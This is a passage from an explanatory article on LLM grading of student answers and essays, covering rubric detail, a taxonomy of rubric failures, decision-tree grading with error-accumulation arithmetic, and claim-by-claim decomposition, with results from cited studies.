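| Metal is a better conductor than wood. | Partial or irrelevant | Partial or irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's colder to begin with. | Partial or contradictory | Partial or contradictory | Partial or contradictory | Contradictory |

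Naming the points is enough to grade only one of the five answers. Saying what counts toward them is enough to grade three more, though each of those decisions could have been the opposite. A teacher who has just taught conduction might accept "better conductor" as shorthand for the heat flow, and would then want the opposite rule, which would be just as definite for the grader to apply.

The choice does matter if someone compares the grader with existing labels. SciEntsBank labels some answers correct even though they leave out part of the reference answer. A rubric that required every part would be clearer than the 2013 definitions but would make the grader disagree with those labels.

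The last addition is examples, and the most informative are pairs that differ in only one respect, because the grader does not have to guess which difference mattered. For example, "They were in the same room, and metal takes heat from your hand faster" is partially correct, while "They are the same temperature, and metal takes heat from your hand faster" is correct.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

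A list of common faults helps in checking a draft. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, compiled one, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). Three experts first wrote free-form criticisms of real rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed ways to group them. The experts then revised the groupings over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until new rubrics revealed no new faults. The table applies the nine faults to the spoon question, with invented examples.

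| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An evaluative word has no anchor | "Correct: explains the effect clearly" |
| Ungrounded verification | A checkable fact has no answer key or checking procedure | "Correct: the physics is accurate", with no reference answer |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements, with no rule for meeting only some | "1 point: covers temperature and heat flow" |
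| Missing criteria | No item covers something the question requires | Credit for the heat flow, and nothing about temperature |
| Rigid | The rubric is stricter than the question | "Must use the term 'thermal conductivity'" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items reward the same thing | "1 point: heat leaves the hand faster. 1 point: metal removes warmth more quickly" |
| Hackability | A superficial feature can earn full marks | "Correct: uses at least three scientific terms" |
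| Misaligned | The rubric grades a different task | "Correct: says which spoon is safer for stirring soup" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items can outweigh the main one | "4 points: full sentences. 1 point: heat flow" |

Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic items make a boundary unclear. Two careful graders could disagree about whether "it just pulls your warmth away" is clear, or whether an answer that covers only the heat flow earns the bundled point. Agreement between graders is a poor test for the other six faults, because they can leave a clear boundary in the wrong place. Every grader can tell whether an answer contains "thermal conductivity", so a rubric that demands the term would produce high agreement while marking down good answers that don't use it.

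RIFT also separates its own neighbouring categories by listing, in each entry, cases where the label does *not* apply and the label to use instead. "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" is subjective language. "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices with no answer key, is ungrounded verification, because the totals have a right answer that the grader has not received. The method works less well elsewhere. "Misaligned" and "rigid" share a single entry, and some cross-references point to "self-contradictory" and "low signal", which are not among RIFT's nine categories.

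Aich and colleagues found the same pairs hard to tell apart when they tested the list. They deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, one fault at a time, and measured how 17 features of each rubric changed. A simple classifier identified the fault from those changes 75% of the time. Most of its errors confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, or misaligned rubrics with rigid ones. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault from the rubric alone, was right 57% of the time. It missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The comparison favours the classifier, which could measure against the undamaged original. Even so, asking an LLM whether a rubric is clear looks like a weak check. The experiment only tested detection, so it doesn't show how much repairing the faults would improve the grades.

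### Rubric detail on short answers

The clearest gains from rubric text come from ALICE, the collection of German school answers. Sun and colleagues gave five LLMs either the names of the levels or question-specific descriptions of them. The models scored how well the answer addressed the question (incorrect, partially correct or correct), whether it used the intended scientific concept, and whether it showed a particular reasoning skill. The figures are macro-F1 scores in percent, with results for level names before the arrow and results for descriptions after it.

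| Grader | Answer to the question | Use of the concept | Reasoning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 48.4 | 38.8 → 37.3 | 28.8 → 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7 → 45.9 | 31.9 → 33.9 | 48.8 → 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 42.0 | 34.4 → 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.0 → 60.2 | 37.1 → 46.1 | 54.1 → 58.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.3 → 64.0 | 42.6 → 59.8 | 43.9 → 57.6 |

With the descriptions, GPT-5-mini gained 14 to 21 points on each of the three tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing on two tasks and lost 12 points on the third, so the descriptions help only models that can use them.

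These gains probably overstate the value of better boundaries. Graders given only the level names saw neither the question nor a sample solution, so they had to judge answers without knowing what the student had been asked. The descriptions supplied that information as well as the boundaries between levels. A fairer baseline, which the experiment did not include, would give the grader the question, the sample solution and the level names.

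Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by always including the question. They tested 11 LLMs on 800 answers to high-school algebra and English questions, with no rubric, with scoring criteria, or with criteria plus examples of correct and incorrect answers. According to the Khan Academy page that accompanies the study, criteria improved agreement with human judges, though some models did very well on some questions without them. Adding examples did not always improve agreement more. The LLMs were most accurate on questions with short answers and a narrow range of acceptable content. However, answers were labelled only correct or incorrect, with 20 of each per question, so the study provides little evidence about partial credit.

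Trained scoring models allow a more direct comparison of descriptions with bare names. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on thousands of graded answers, first with a description of each level in the input and then with just "Incorrect", "Partially Correct" and "Correct". The descriptions did better in 23 of 32 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, four ways of computing the score and four test sets. With the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, they did better in all eight comparisons on SciEntsBank, by about 4 points of macro-F1 on average. On Beetle the average gain was close to zero. Each result comes from one training run, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

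A model trained on thousands of graded answers can learn what "partially correct" means even without a definition. A prompted grader that isn't given one has only the label and what the underlying model already associates with it. The small gains in this experiment therefore don't justify leaving definitions out of a prompt.

### Rubric detail on essays and assignments

For essays, a short rubric gives most of the benefit. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four LLMs rate 12,100 essays by learners of English, using the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or no rubric. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, a rubric improved weighted kappa, but the full version beat the summary by less than 0.01 or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate as the rubric got longer, because it gave increasingly high scores.

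Two features of the test limited what extra detail could achieve. The experts' ratings had only three levels, so Yoshida converted scores of 4 and 5 to "high" and scores of 0 to 2 to "low". After this conversion, the test could not show whether the full rubric helped separate a 4 from a 5. The short rubric also contains little about the boundaries between levels. It describes a 4 as having points that "could be clearer" and a 3 as work that "lacks depth or clarity", which may convey the general order of the levels but not where each one begins.

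Newer models give a similar result on university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested no rubric, condensed grade boundaries, and the university's full rubric on psychology assignments from three British universities. In the 146 assignments used for this comparison, the full rubric increased Gemini 3 Flash's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100, but changed the errors of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by no more than 0.06. Claude and Gemini were most accurate with no rubric, and GPT was most accurate with the condensed boundaries. An instruction to stop bunching marks in the middle of the scale didn't help any of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

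Gemini's Flash models may be able to handle rubrics, even though they did worst in both studies. Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the small models that did well on the Khan Academy questions. At Cambridge, the best of 27 prompts for Gemini 3 Flash included the full rubric, although that result comes from only 27 assignments and may be luck.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that several descriptors in Estonia's detailed exam rubric require subjective interpretation, which is difficult for both human raters and automated systems. Removing the rubric would not fix this, because the human marks used as the standard would still depend on the same loose descriptors.

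*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) studied LLM judges more generally and found that highly detailed instructions helped only a little. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, sometimes matched human judgements better than a prompted grade did, especially on writing quality. This suggests that models have already learned a general standard of good writing, which instructions barely change. However, the study measured agreement by correlation, which stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount.

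### Rubrics written by people and by LLMs

Writing a definition for every level of every question is slow, so researchers often have an LLM do it. Sun and colleagues compared LLM-written rubrics with human-written ones in their trained scoring models. On ASAP-SAS, a collection of English school answers, switching to the LLM's rubrics lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points on average over eight comparisons. On ALICE, the LLM's rubrics did worse in seven of eight comparisons and lowered macro-F1 by 1.6 points on average. The models had not seen the ALICE test questions in training. They had seen the ASAP-SAS questions, so they could learn the boundaries between levels from graded answers, regardless of the rubric.

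One ALICE question asks students for scientific questions about the colours and patterns of guppies. The human rubric has three levels, for no suitable question, one, or at least two. The LLM's rubric gives the middle level to questions that are "less precise and less in-depth", and the top level to several precise questions that show a deep understanding of concepts such as differences between the sexes. A student with two simple but testable questions would get the top level under the human rubric and probably the middle one under the LLM's. The LLM's rubric is longer and sounds more demanding, but it replaces a count with subjective language.

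For an ASAP-SAS question about what information is missing from an experiment, the LLM kept the human rubric's count of missing details and added examples of them. These examples leave the original boundaries largely intact, which may be another reason the two kinds of rubric scored about the same on ASAP-SAS.

*Grade Like a Human* (2024) reports that fine-grained rubrics improved grading considerably on the OS dataset but made it worse on the Mohler dataset. The human markers had scored the OS answers using the same fine-grained rubric. The Mohler dataset has no such criteria, so an algorithm generated them, and the LLM may have been applying distinctions that the original markers never made. The difference can't be due only to the rubric being machine-generated, because generated rubrics also improved results on complex OS questions. RAND has also tested metaprompting, in which a model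 expands the rubric automatically.

### When detail helps and when it adds noise

The strongest argument for detailed rubrics is that they supply a teacher's conventions, which a model cannot infer from the subject alone. Even a model trained on all the relevant physics may have no basis for deciding whether "better conductor" earns credit in a particular class. This argument applies best to short answers with identifiable content, where a few sentences can settle many borderline cases. Most of the evidence for detail also comes from such answers. Detail makes grades easier to explain, too. The Salamandra developers knew of studies suggesting that rubrics without level descriptions might agree better with people, but they wrote descriptions anyway because they wanted to know what each score meant.

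The argument against adding detail is that each sentence gives the model more to interpret, and some sentences have no bearing on the decision. Yoshida suggests that long prompts may have impaired Gemini's performance. In a short-answer example from ALICE, level descriptions raised GPT-4o-mini's score for judging the use of concepts from 37.1 to 46.1, but adding the question and sample solution lowered it to 36.9. Unhelpful text is a bigger risk with essays, where rubrics mostly consist of general terms such as "clear" and "well organised". The model can already interpret these terms to some extent, and adding more of them does not specify how clear an essay has to be for a 4.

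In these studies, each short-answer rubric was written for one question, while the essay rubrics applied to many, so how specific a rubric is may matter more than the length of the student's work. An essay rubric that listed the arguments expected for one title might help as much as a good short-answer rubric does. The effects of a rubric's length and content also need to be tested separately, which could be done by padding a short rubric with irrelevant text until it is as long as the long one. If the grader did as well with the padded rubric as with the short one, the long rubric's content would be the problem.

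## Grading by a sequence of smaller questions

Even with a well-written rubric, an LLM grader has to weigh relevance, correctness and completeness together and give one label. Cong and colleagues suggest having the grader judge these one at a time. It would decide whether an answer is on topic, then whether it contains correct propositions, then whether it contradicts the reference answer, and finally whether it includes all the required content.

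Cong and colleagues hope this will reduce the drift towards "partially correct" on hard answers. In a flat five-way prompt, where the grader chooses from a list of all five labels, an undecided grader can pick the middle one directly. None of the smaller questions has a middle option. The grader reaches "partially correct" only by answering that something is right, nothing is contradicted, and something is missing.

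They did not test the procedure, and an undecided grader could still end up at the middle grade by giving the cautious answer to each question. For example, the answers "yes, some of this is right", "no, I can't see a clear contradiction" and "no, it isn't quite complete" lead to "partially correct". The sequence helps only if graders answer the smaller questions more reliably than the overall question.

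### A decision tree for the five labels

Cong and colleagues name four topics but do not say which reply leads to which label, so the tree below fills in those links. It also starts with a question about domain content, because a relevance question alone cannot distinguish "I don't know" from a true remark about something else.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Does the answer say anything about the subject? | Continue | Non-domain |
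| Relevance | Does it address the question? | Continue | Irrelevant |
| Correct content | Does it make at least one point from the reference answer? | Continue | Continue, but keep this reply |
| Contradiction | Does it state the opposite of any point? | Contradictory | Irrelevant if it made no correct point; otherwise continue |
| Completeness | Does it make every point? | Correct | Partially correct |

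After asking whether an answer has any correct content, the grader must also ask whether it contains a contradiction, because an answer with no correct point may be either contradictory or irrelevant.

The relevance question is logically unnecessary, because an answer that does not address the question makes none of the reference answer's points and contradicts none of them, so it would be graded "irrelevant" anyway. Asking about relevance is useful only if it prevents a later mistake. It might, since Deng and colleagues found that their grader marked many irrelevant answers as partially correct, presumably because it credited them with correct points they did not make. However, the grader may also reject some good answers as off topic.

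The contradiction question needs different wording for different datasets. Suppose a student writes that metal feels colder because it is shiny. This is wrong but doesn't state the opposite of either point about the spoons. It would probably count as irrelevant under the facet rules that Dzikovska and colleagues used for SciEntsBank, because it neither matches nor contradicts any expected facet. Beetle's annotators had a separate category for completely incorrect answers, which Dzikovska and colleagues later merged into "contradictory". A tree for Beetle should therefore ask whether the answer says anything false in reply to the question, not only whether it states the opposite of the reference answer.

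### Four answers and two orders

The next table traces four invented answers to the spoon question through the tree. As before, naming a property of metal does not count as saying that heat leaves the hand faster.

| Student's answer | Domain | Relevance | Correct content | Contradiction | Completeness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this going to be on the test? | No | – | – | – | – | Non-domain |
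| Metal is a better conductor than wood. | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | Irrelevant |
| Metal takes heat from your hand faster. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partially correct |
| Metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's colder to begin with. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Contradictory |

Now suppose the grader asks about completeness before contradiction, and stops with the label "partially correct" if an answer is incomplete but has at least one correct point. The first three labels stay the same. The last answer makes only one of the two points, so it is now labeled "partially correct", and the grader never asks whether it contradicts anything. A tutor following that label would encourage the student to add to the answer, even though the student still believes the metal spoon is colder.

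The order of the questions therefore decides which label an answer gets when it qualifies for two. Asking about contradiction first reproduces the rule Dzikovska and colleagues used, while a teacher who wants to reward the correct half of a mixed answer would ask about completeness first. The order should affect few labels on Beetle or SciEntsBank, because mixed answers were rare in both, but it could matter a great deal for longer answers.

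### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a grader answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance of getting $k$ questions right in a row is $0.95^k$. For the four proposed questions this is

$$0.95^4 = 0.81$$

If the first question settles an answer's label, the grader has only one question to get right, so it labels the answer correctly 95% of the time. With the domain question added, the longest path has five questions, and the grader has a 77% chance of getting all five right.

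| True label | Chance of the right label |
|---|---|
| Non-domain | 95% |
| Irrelevant, does not address the question | 95% |
| Irrelevant, addresses the question but makes no correct point | 86% |
| Contradictory | 86% |
| Partially correct | 77% |
| Correct | 77% |

Irrelevant answers are labelled correctly more often than the number of questions suggests, because some of the grader's mistakes don't change the final label. If the grader wrongly lets an off-topic answer past the relevance question, it can still reach "irrelevant" two questions later. A contradictory answer keeps its label whatever the grader says about correct content, so only three replies matter. Correct and partially correct answers have no such harmless mistakes, so accumulated error most affects the neighbouring categories that the procedure should separate.

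The sequence can still be a good idea even though errors accumulate across its questions. With the mix of labels in the SciEntsBank test data, a grader that was 95% accurate on each question would label between 81% and 83% of answers correctly. Deng and colleagues' grader scored 57% with a flat five-way prompt, and a grader using the sequence would need about 86% accuracy on each question to match that. Whether the sequence is worth using depends on whether real graders can be that accurate, including on the completeness question.

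Mistakes on earlier questions also cause larger grading errors. Misjudging domain content can turn a correct answer into a non-domain one, whereas misjudging completeness only makes it partially correct. The early questions should therefore be the easiest for the grader.

Accuracy on individual questions can be far below 86%. In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) had LLMs score the speech of young children playing with an examiner. Trained coders normally assign each score, from 0 to 5, by working through a tree of yes-or-no questions. For each of 326 six-minute segments, the LLMs answered the same questions in separate calls, without seeing their earlier replies. A final score counted as correct only if the LLM answered every question along the true path correctly.

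The table gives the results for Gemma 4 12B, the best model overall, using transcripts that identified the speakers. The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible reply or code. A grader that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50% on a single question.

| | Back-and-forth exchanges on a topic | Repetitive or echoed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 84.2% | 55.3% |
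| Question 2 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Question 3 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Question 4 | 52.0% | 54.2% |
| Question 5 | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| Question 6 | 66.7% | – |
| Final code | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| Final code, by chance | 14.3% | 16.7% |

On several questions, the model defaulted to one answer. When asked whether the child had answered at least two linked questions on the same topic, it said no in 21 of 22 cases and missed every case where the correct answer was yes. When asked about unusual speech other than repetition, it leaned towards yes and got 21 of the 28 "no" cases wrong. Yes-or-no questions evidently do not prevent a grader from defaulting to one answer.

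The separate replies made the faults easier to find. Prescott and colleagues examined the worst question for each score and found that the model required a more explicit link between successive questions than the clinical criteria do. They also traced some errors to the transcript, where "A cookie!" had become "I'm cookie", which the model interpreted as odd self-reference. A single score from 0 to 5 would have shown neither problem. The study did not test having the LLM choose the score directly, so it cannot show whether the tree helped or hurt.

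### When errors fall on the same answers

The 81% figure assumes that mistakes on the four questions are independent, which is close to the worst case. If no answer had more than one mistake, 4 × 5% = 20% of answers would be affected, leaving 80% with four correct replies. If the mistakes always fell on the same answers, 95% would have four correct replies.

Mistakes probably cluster on hard answers. Suppose that a grader always answers correctly on the easiest 80% of answers and is right 75% of the time on the other 20%. Its average accuracy per question is still 95%, but its chance of getting all four right is now

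$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75^4 = 0.86$$

The overall figure is better than under independence, but the grader gets all four questions right on only 32% of the hard answers. These are the borderline answers that the sequence was supposed to help with, and an average over all answers could hide how badly the grader does on them.

### One call or several

A grader can answer all the questions in one call, answer each in a separate call, or answer them in a conversation where it sees its earlier replies. A single call is cheapest, but the model may settle on a label early and answer the remaining questions to fit. Separate calls prevent that but cost more, and stopping early saves less than it might seem. Nearly two thirds of the SciEntsBank test answers are correct or partially correct and need all five questions. Even if grading stopped at the relevance question for every irrelevant answer, it would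 still average about four calls per answer.

Experiments have not settled whether LLMs grade more accurately when they rate every criterion at once or one at a time. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 15 openly downloadable LLMs to grade 631 German responses by university students of economics, medicine and related subjects. Some prompts asked for all the ratings at once, while others asked for one at a time and kept the earlier messages in view. The researchers replaced one human rater with an LLM and measured how agreement within the group changed. One-at-a-time prompts gave the best result on 37 of the medical criteria, more than any other kind of prompt. They were best on 9 of the economics criteria, second to prompts that included a transcript of the raters' training meeting, which were best on 10. A second statistical test favoured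 prompts built mostly on the all-at-once version.

Showing a model its earlier replies can also do harm. In *Decomposing Visual Classification*, Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025) had image-capable models identify traffic signs, handwritten digits and everyday objects by working down a tree of questions. Adding the previous questions and replies to each prompt generally made the models less accurate. Elmansoury and colleagues suggest that this history filled the prompt with unnecessary information. In a grading conversation, the history could also present an early mistake to the model as fact.

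### Questions that end the grading

A gating question is one that can end the grading by itself, such as the domain and relevance questions in the tree. It needs to be very accurate if few answers should fail it. Dzikovska and colleagues count 23 non-domain answers among the 5,835 in the SciEntsBank test data. A domain question with 95% accuracy would catch about 22 of these and wrongly reject about 290 others. To wrongly reject fewer than 23, it would have to be wrong on less than 0.4% of the in-domain answers. An LLM might manage this, since "I don't know" is easy to recognise, but the question could improve the overall score on this dataset only slightly. In Beetle's test data, where 5% of answers are non-domain, a question with 95% accuracy would reject about as many in-domain answers as non-domain ones.

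Baumartz and colleagues used a rubric with a gating question, which asks whether the student made a serious attempt and did not miss the subject entirely. If a human rater answers no, every other criterion gets the lowest value. Human raters answered yes in 94% of cases. The LLMs always answered yes on seven of the eight tasks, even though every task had at least one blank response. On the eighth task, they answered no in about 4% of ratings.

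Baumartz and colleagues planned two ways of handling a "no" on the gating question. The strict version set all the other criteria to the lowest value, as the human raters did. The lenient version kept the LLM's other ratings, so that one mistaken "no" would not override them. The two versions gave no visibly different results because the LLMs so rarely answered "no". The gating question therefore did little harm, but it also filtered out almost nothing.

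Human agreement on the question varied widely between tasks. On a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, it was 0.89 for a medical task about a spider bite and 0.15 for an economics task about a pilots' strike. The raters on the strike task were still unanimous on 93% of responses. When nearly every answer is yes, a few disagreements are enough to sharply lower a chance-corrected score, so anyone checking a gating question should also read the individual responses that failed it.

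### Five scores instead of five questions

The closest work on SciEntsBank uses similar questions but does not ask them in order. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) tested OCG-PRES, which scores an answer from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions. Domain relevance matches the relevance question, concept coverage and relation accuracy together match the question about correct propositions, and contradiction control and reasoning completeness match the last two questions. GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each scored 996 answers three times, and an answer's overall score was the average of its five dimension scores.

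These averages separated correct answers from the rest fairly well. Their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.909 for GPT, 0.900 for DeepSeek and 0.872 for Qianwen. The best method without an LLM, which combined answer length and word overlap, reached 0.756. When Zhao and Li counted averages of 3 or more as correct, agreement with the official labels (kappa) was 0.589 for GPT, 0.583 for DeepSeek and 0.494 for Qianwen.

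GPT's kappa is higher than the 0.51 that Deng and colleagues' grader reached with two labels, but the studies used different models and answers, so the difference does not show that the five dimensions helped. The error counts imply that 250 of Zhao and Li's 996 answers (25%) were correct, compared with 42% in the full test data. Zhao and Li acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the scheme improves on a holistic grader, because they did not have the same models grade the same answers holistically.

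| Official label | GPT | DeepSeek | Qianwen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.18 | 3.13 | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| Partially correct | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Irrelevant | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Contradictory | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Non-domain | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The average scores fall in a sensible order, but those for irrelevant and contradictory answers are close, differing by only 0.07 for GPT. Answers can have similar averages even when their dimension scores are very different. "The metal spoon is at a lower temperature" might score 2 for concepts, 0 for relations, 1 for reasoning, 0 for contradiction control and 4 for relevance. "Metal conducts electricity and wood doesn't" might score 0, 0, 0, 4 and 3 on the same dimensions. Both average 1.4. A tree with a separate question about contradiction would distinguish these two answers.

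How well the grader separates correct from partially correct answers also depends on the cut-off score. Qianwen gave correct answers an average score of just under 3, so with a cut-off of 3 it missed half of them. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 raised the share it found from 50% to 79%, but the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right fell from 74% to 57%.

Zhao and Li also provide evidence that errors cluster. With the cut-off at 3, each of the three models was wrong on 15% to 17% of answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about 4 answers, but they were wrong together on 89. This clustering is across models, not across questions, but it is consistent with some answers being hard to grade however the question is asked.

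GPT's average score for an answer was exactly the same in two runs only 36% of the time, and the typical difference was 0.24 points. The ranking of answers hardly changed, so Zhao and Li's reliability figures are very high, between 0.977 and 0.992. Differences this small have little effect on an average over many answers, but in a tree they could move a borderline answer onto a different path.

### Ordered questions against a flat prompt

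Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of ordered questions with a flat five-way prompt for grading answers. The nearest experiment is in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on a different five-way task, classifying the results of a web search. The results might agree, give different answers that are all correct, reflect a difference of opinion, include outdated information, or include misinformation. The models were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted reply and do not write text.

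In the flat version, each model chose among the five categories. In the tree version, it answered five yes-or-no questions in one request: whether the results differ, whether they could all be correct, whether the topic is a matter of opinion, whether the answer has changed over time, and whether some results are wrong. A formula then combined the answers. The table shows accuracy on 406 searches for five of the models.

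| Model | Flat question | First tree | Reordered tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 66.7% | 56.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3% | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 63.5% |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0% | 37.2% | 39.9% |

All 11 models were less accurate with the first tree, by 16 points on average. Khatri and colleagues traced the problem in one model, Jev 1.13, to the question of whether the results could all be correct. Let $d$ be the probability that the results differ, $c$ the probability that they could all be correct, and $o$ the probability that the topic is a matter of opinion. The first tree used

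$$P(\text{all correct}) = d\,c$$

and divided what was left, $d(1-c)$, among opinion, outdated information and misinformation. On matters of opinion, the model's average value for $c$ was 0.69, because opposing opinions can all seem acceptable. If $d$ is 1, "all correct" gets 0.69 and the other three categories share 0.31. The true category loses before its own question has any effect. On the test data, the model put 89 of the 102 opinion cases under "all correct".

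The reordered tree asks about opinion first:

$$P(\text{opinion}) = d\,o, \qquad P(\text{all correct}) = d\,(1-o)\,c$$

If $o$ is 0.7, opinion now gets 0.70 and "all correct" gets 0.21. The new formula also treats misinformation as whatever conflict remains after the other explanations. Applied to the same replies as the old formula, it improved every model's accuracy by 3 to 18 points. Even so, no model did significantly better than with the flat question. Seven did about the same, and four did significantly worse. Khatri and colleagues had chosen the new order after studying Jev 1.13's mistakes, and it did not suit all the other models.

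A grading tree could fail in the same way. Correct, partially correct and mixed answers all deserve a yes to the question "Does the answer make at least one correct point?", so a label assigned on a yes would also go to answers that belong under other labels. A flat prompt avoids this because the grader sees all the labels together and can find "partially correct" plausible but "contradictory" more plausible, whereas a yes-or-no question presents only one possibility.

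The comparison has other flaws. The flat question came with the benchmark's own definitions and examples, while Khatri and colleagues wrote new questions for the tree, so wording may explain some of the difference. Putting the tree's questions in one request may also have hurt its results, since earlier studies found that decision models lean towards yes when they answer many such questions together. An LLM that reasons in text before each reply might do better.

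The image experiments also favoured flat prompts. With GPT-4o, the tree reduced accuracy from 66% to 50% on traffic signs, from 92% to 35% on handwritten digits, from 88% to 76% on ten kinds of everyday object, and from 69% to 45% on a set of 80. GPT-4o had answered 98.2% of the traffic-sign questions correctly when Elmansoury and colleagues told it which sign the questions were about. At that rate, it would complete the tree's longest path, 16 questions, without a mistake 75% of the time. Its actual accuracy was 50%, so it must have answered the questions much less reliably when it had only the image. A grader may likewise define "complete" correctly and still misjudge whether a particular answer is complete.

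Some of the tree's errors came from the order of its questions. The question of whether a sign showed a pedestrian came before the question of whether it showed a pedestrian with a child, so every sign with a child was classified as a plain pedestrian sign and never reached the later question. Similarly, if a grading tree checked whether an answer was partially correct before checking whether it was complete, correct answers would be graded as partially correct.

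These models and tasks are too different from answer grading to settle whether Cong and colleagues' proposal would work, but a direct test would be easy to run. The same LLM could label SciEntsBank answers with a flat prompt and with the tree, using the same definitions in both. If it answered all of the tree's questions for each student answer, including those the tree would normally skip, researchers could compare different question orders without new LLM calls. They could also count how often the flat prompt and the tree each chose "partially correct" for the hardest answers, the error that the sequence is meant to reduce.

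## Breaking down the answer or breaking down the reference

With a decision tree, the grader still has to answer two large questions: whether the answer contradicts the reference, and whether it includes every point in the reference. The grader can split these questions by listing claims and checking them one at a time. In answer-side decomposition, it lists the claims in the student's answer and looks for each one in the reference. In reference-side decomposition, it lists the points in the reference and looks for each one in the answer. In two-sided decomposition, it does both.

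### What each list can find

Suppose a student explains why the metal spoon feels cold by writing, "Metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's shiny." The student omits the reference answer's point that the spoons have the same temperature, and gives a false reason.

An answer-side grader lists the student's claims and checks each one against the reference. The reference supports the claim about heat but not the one about shininess, so the grader finds the false reason. It misses the omission because the student never mentioned temperature, so temperature isn't on its list. A reference-side grader lists the points in the reference and checks the answer for each one. It marks heat as present and temperature as missing, but it misses the false reason because shininess isn't on its list. The answer-side grader would therefore find no mistake if the student dropped the false reason but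 still left out temperature, and the reference-side grader would find none if the student added temperature but kept the false reason.

| Student's answer | Answer-side list | Reference-side list |
|---|---|---|
| Metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's shiny. | 1 of 2 claims unsupported | 1 of 2 points missing |
| Metal takes heat from your hand faster. | Nothing wrong | 1 of 2 points missing |
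| They're the same temperature, but metal takes heat from your hand faster because it's shiny. | 1 of 3 claims unsupported | Nothing wrong |

An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the reference supports, and its recall is the share of the reference's points that the answer covers. Claim-by-claim checking of model-written text largely goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims.

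Answers that make more claims tend to cover a larger share of the reference facts, but the evidence supports a smaller share of their claims. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measured both shares for six models. On one set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote about eight claims for every reference fact. It covered more of the reference facts than any other model (44%), but the evidence supported the smallest share of its claims (29%). GPT-4o-mini wrote about five claims per fact. It covered almost as many facts (43%), and the evidence supported 39% of its claims.

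An unsupported claim may still be true. In the same experiments, the largest group of claims was neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence. An answer-side grader therefore needs a third verdict for claims the reference doesn't address. Without it, a student who adds a true remark about copper pans is penalized the same way as one who says the metal spoon is colder.

An LLM may also fail to notice omissions unless it has a list to check against. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what had been removed from a text. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing, but they improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. A list of reference points may help in the same way, since it gives the grader an entry to fill in for each point, including those the answer omits.

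### Four prompts for the same answers

In *A Matched Holistic Rubric Rivals Self-Decomposing Atomic Judges*, Zhang (2026) compared the three kinds of decomposition with holistic grading. The holistic prompt told the grader not to list claims and to consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style bias. In each design, the grader received the question, the reference and the answer, and used a single call to write any lists and choose a verdict of supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang scored only the verdict, so a grader that listed a missing point but still chose "supported" got no credit for listing it.

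Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite graded with all four designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the answer-side and holistic ones. They worked on three datasets, each with 200 questions and two answers per question, or 400 rows:

- **ASQA** has ambiguous questions, and its reference answers cover several readings of each. The partial answers address only about half of those readings.
- **QAMPARI** has questions with many correct answers. The partial answers give the first half of the list.
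- **TruthfulQA** has questions that invite common misconceptions. The wrong answers are typically those misconceptions.

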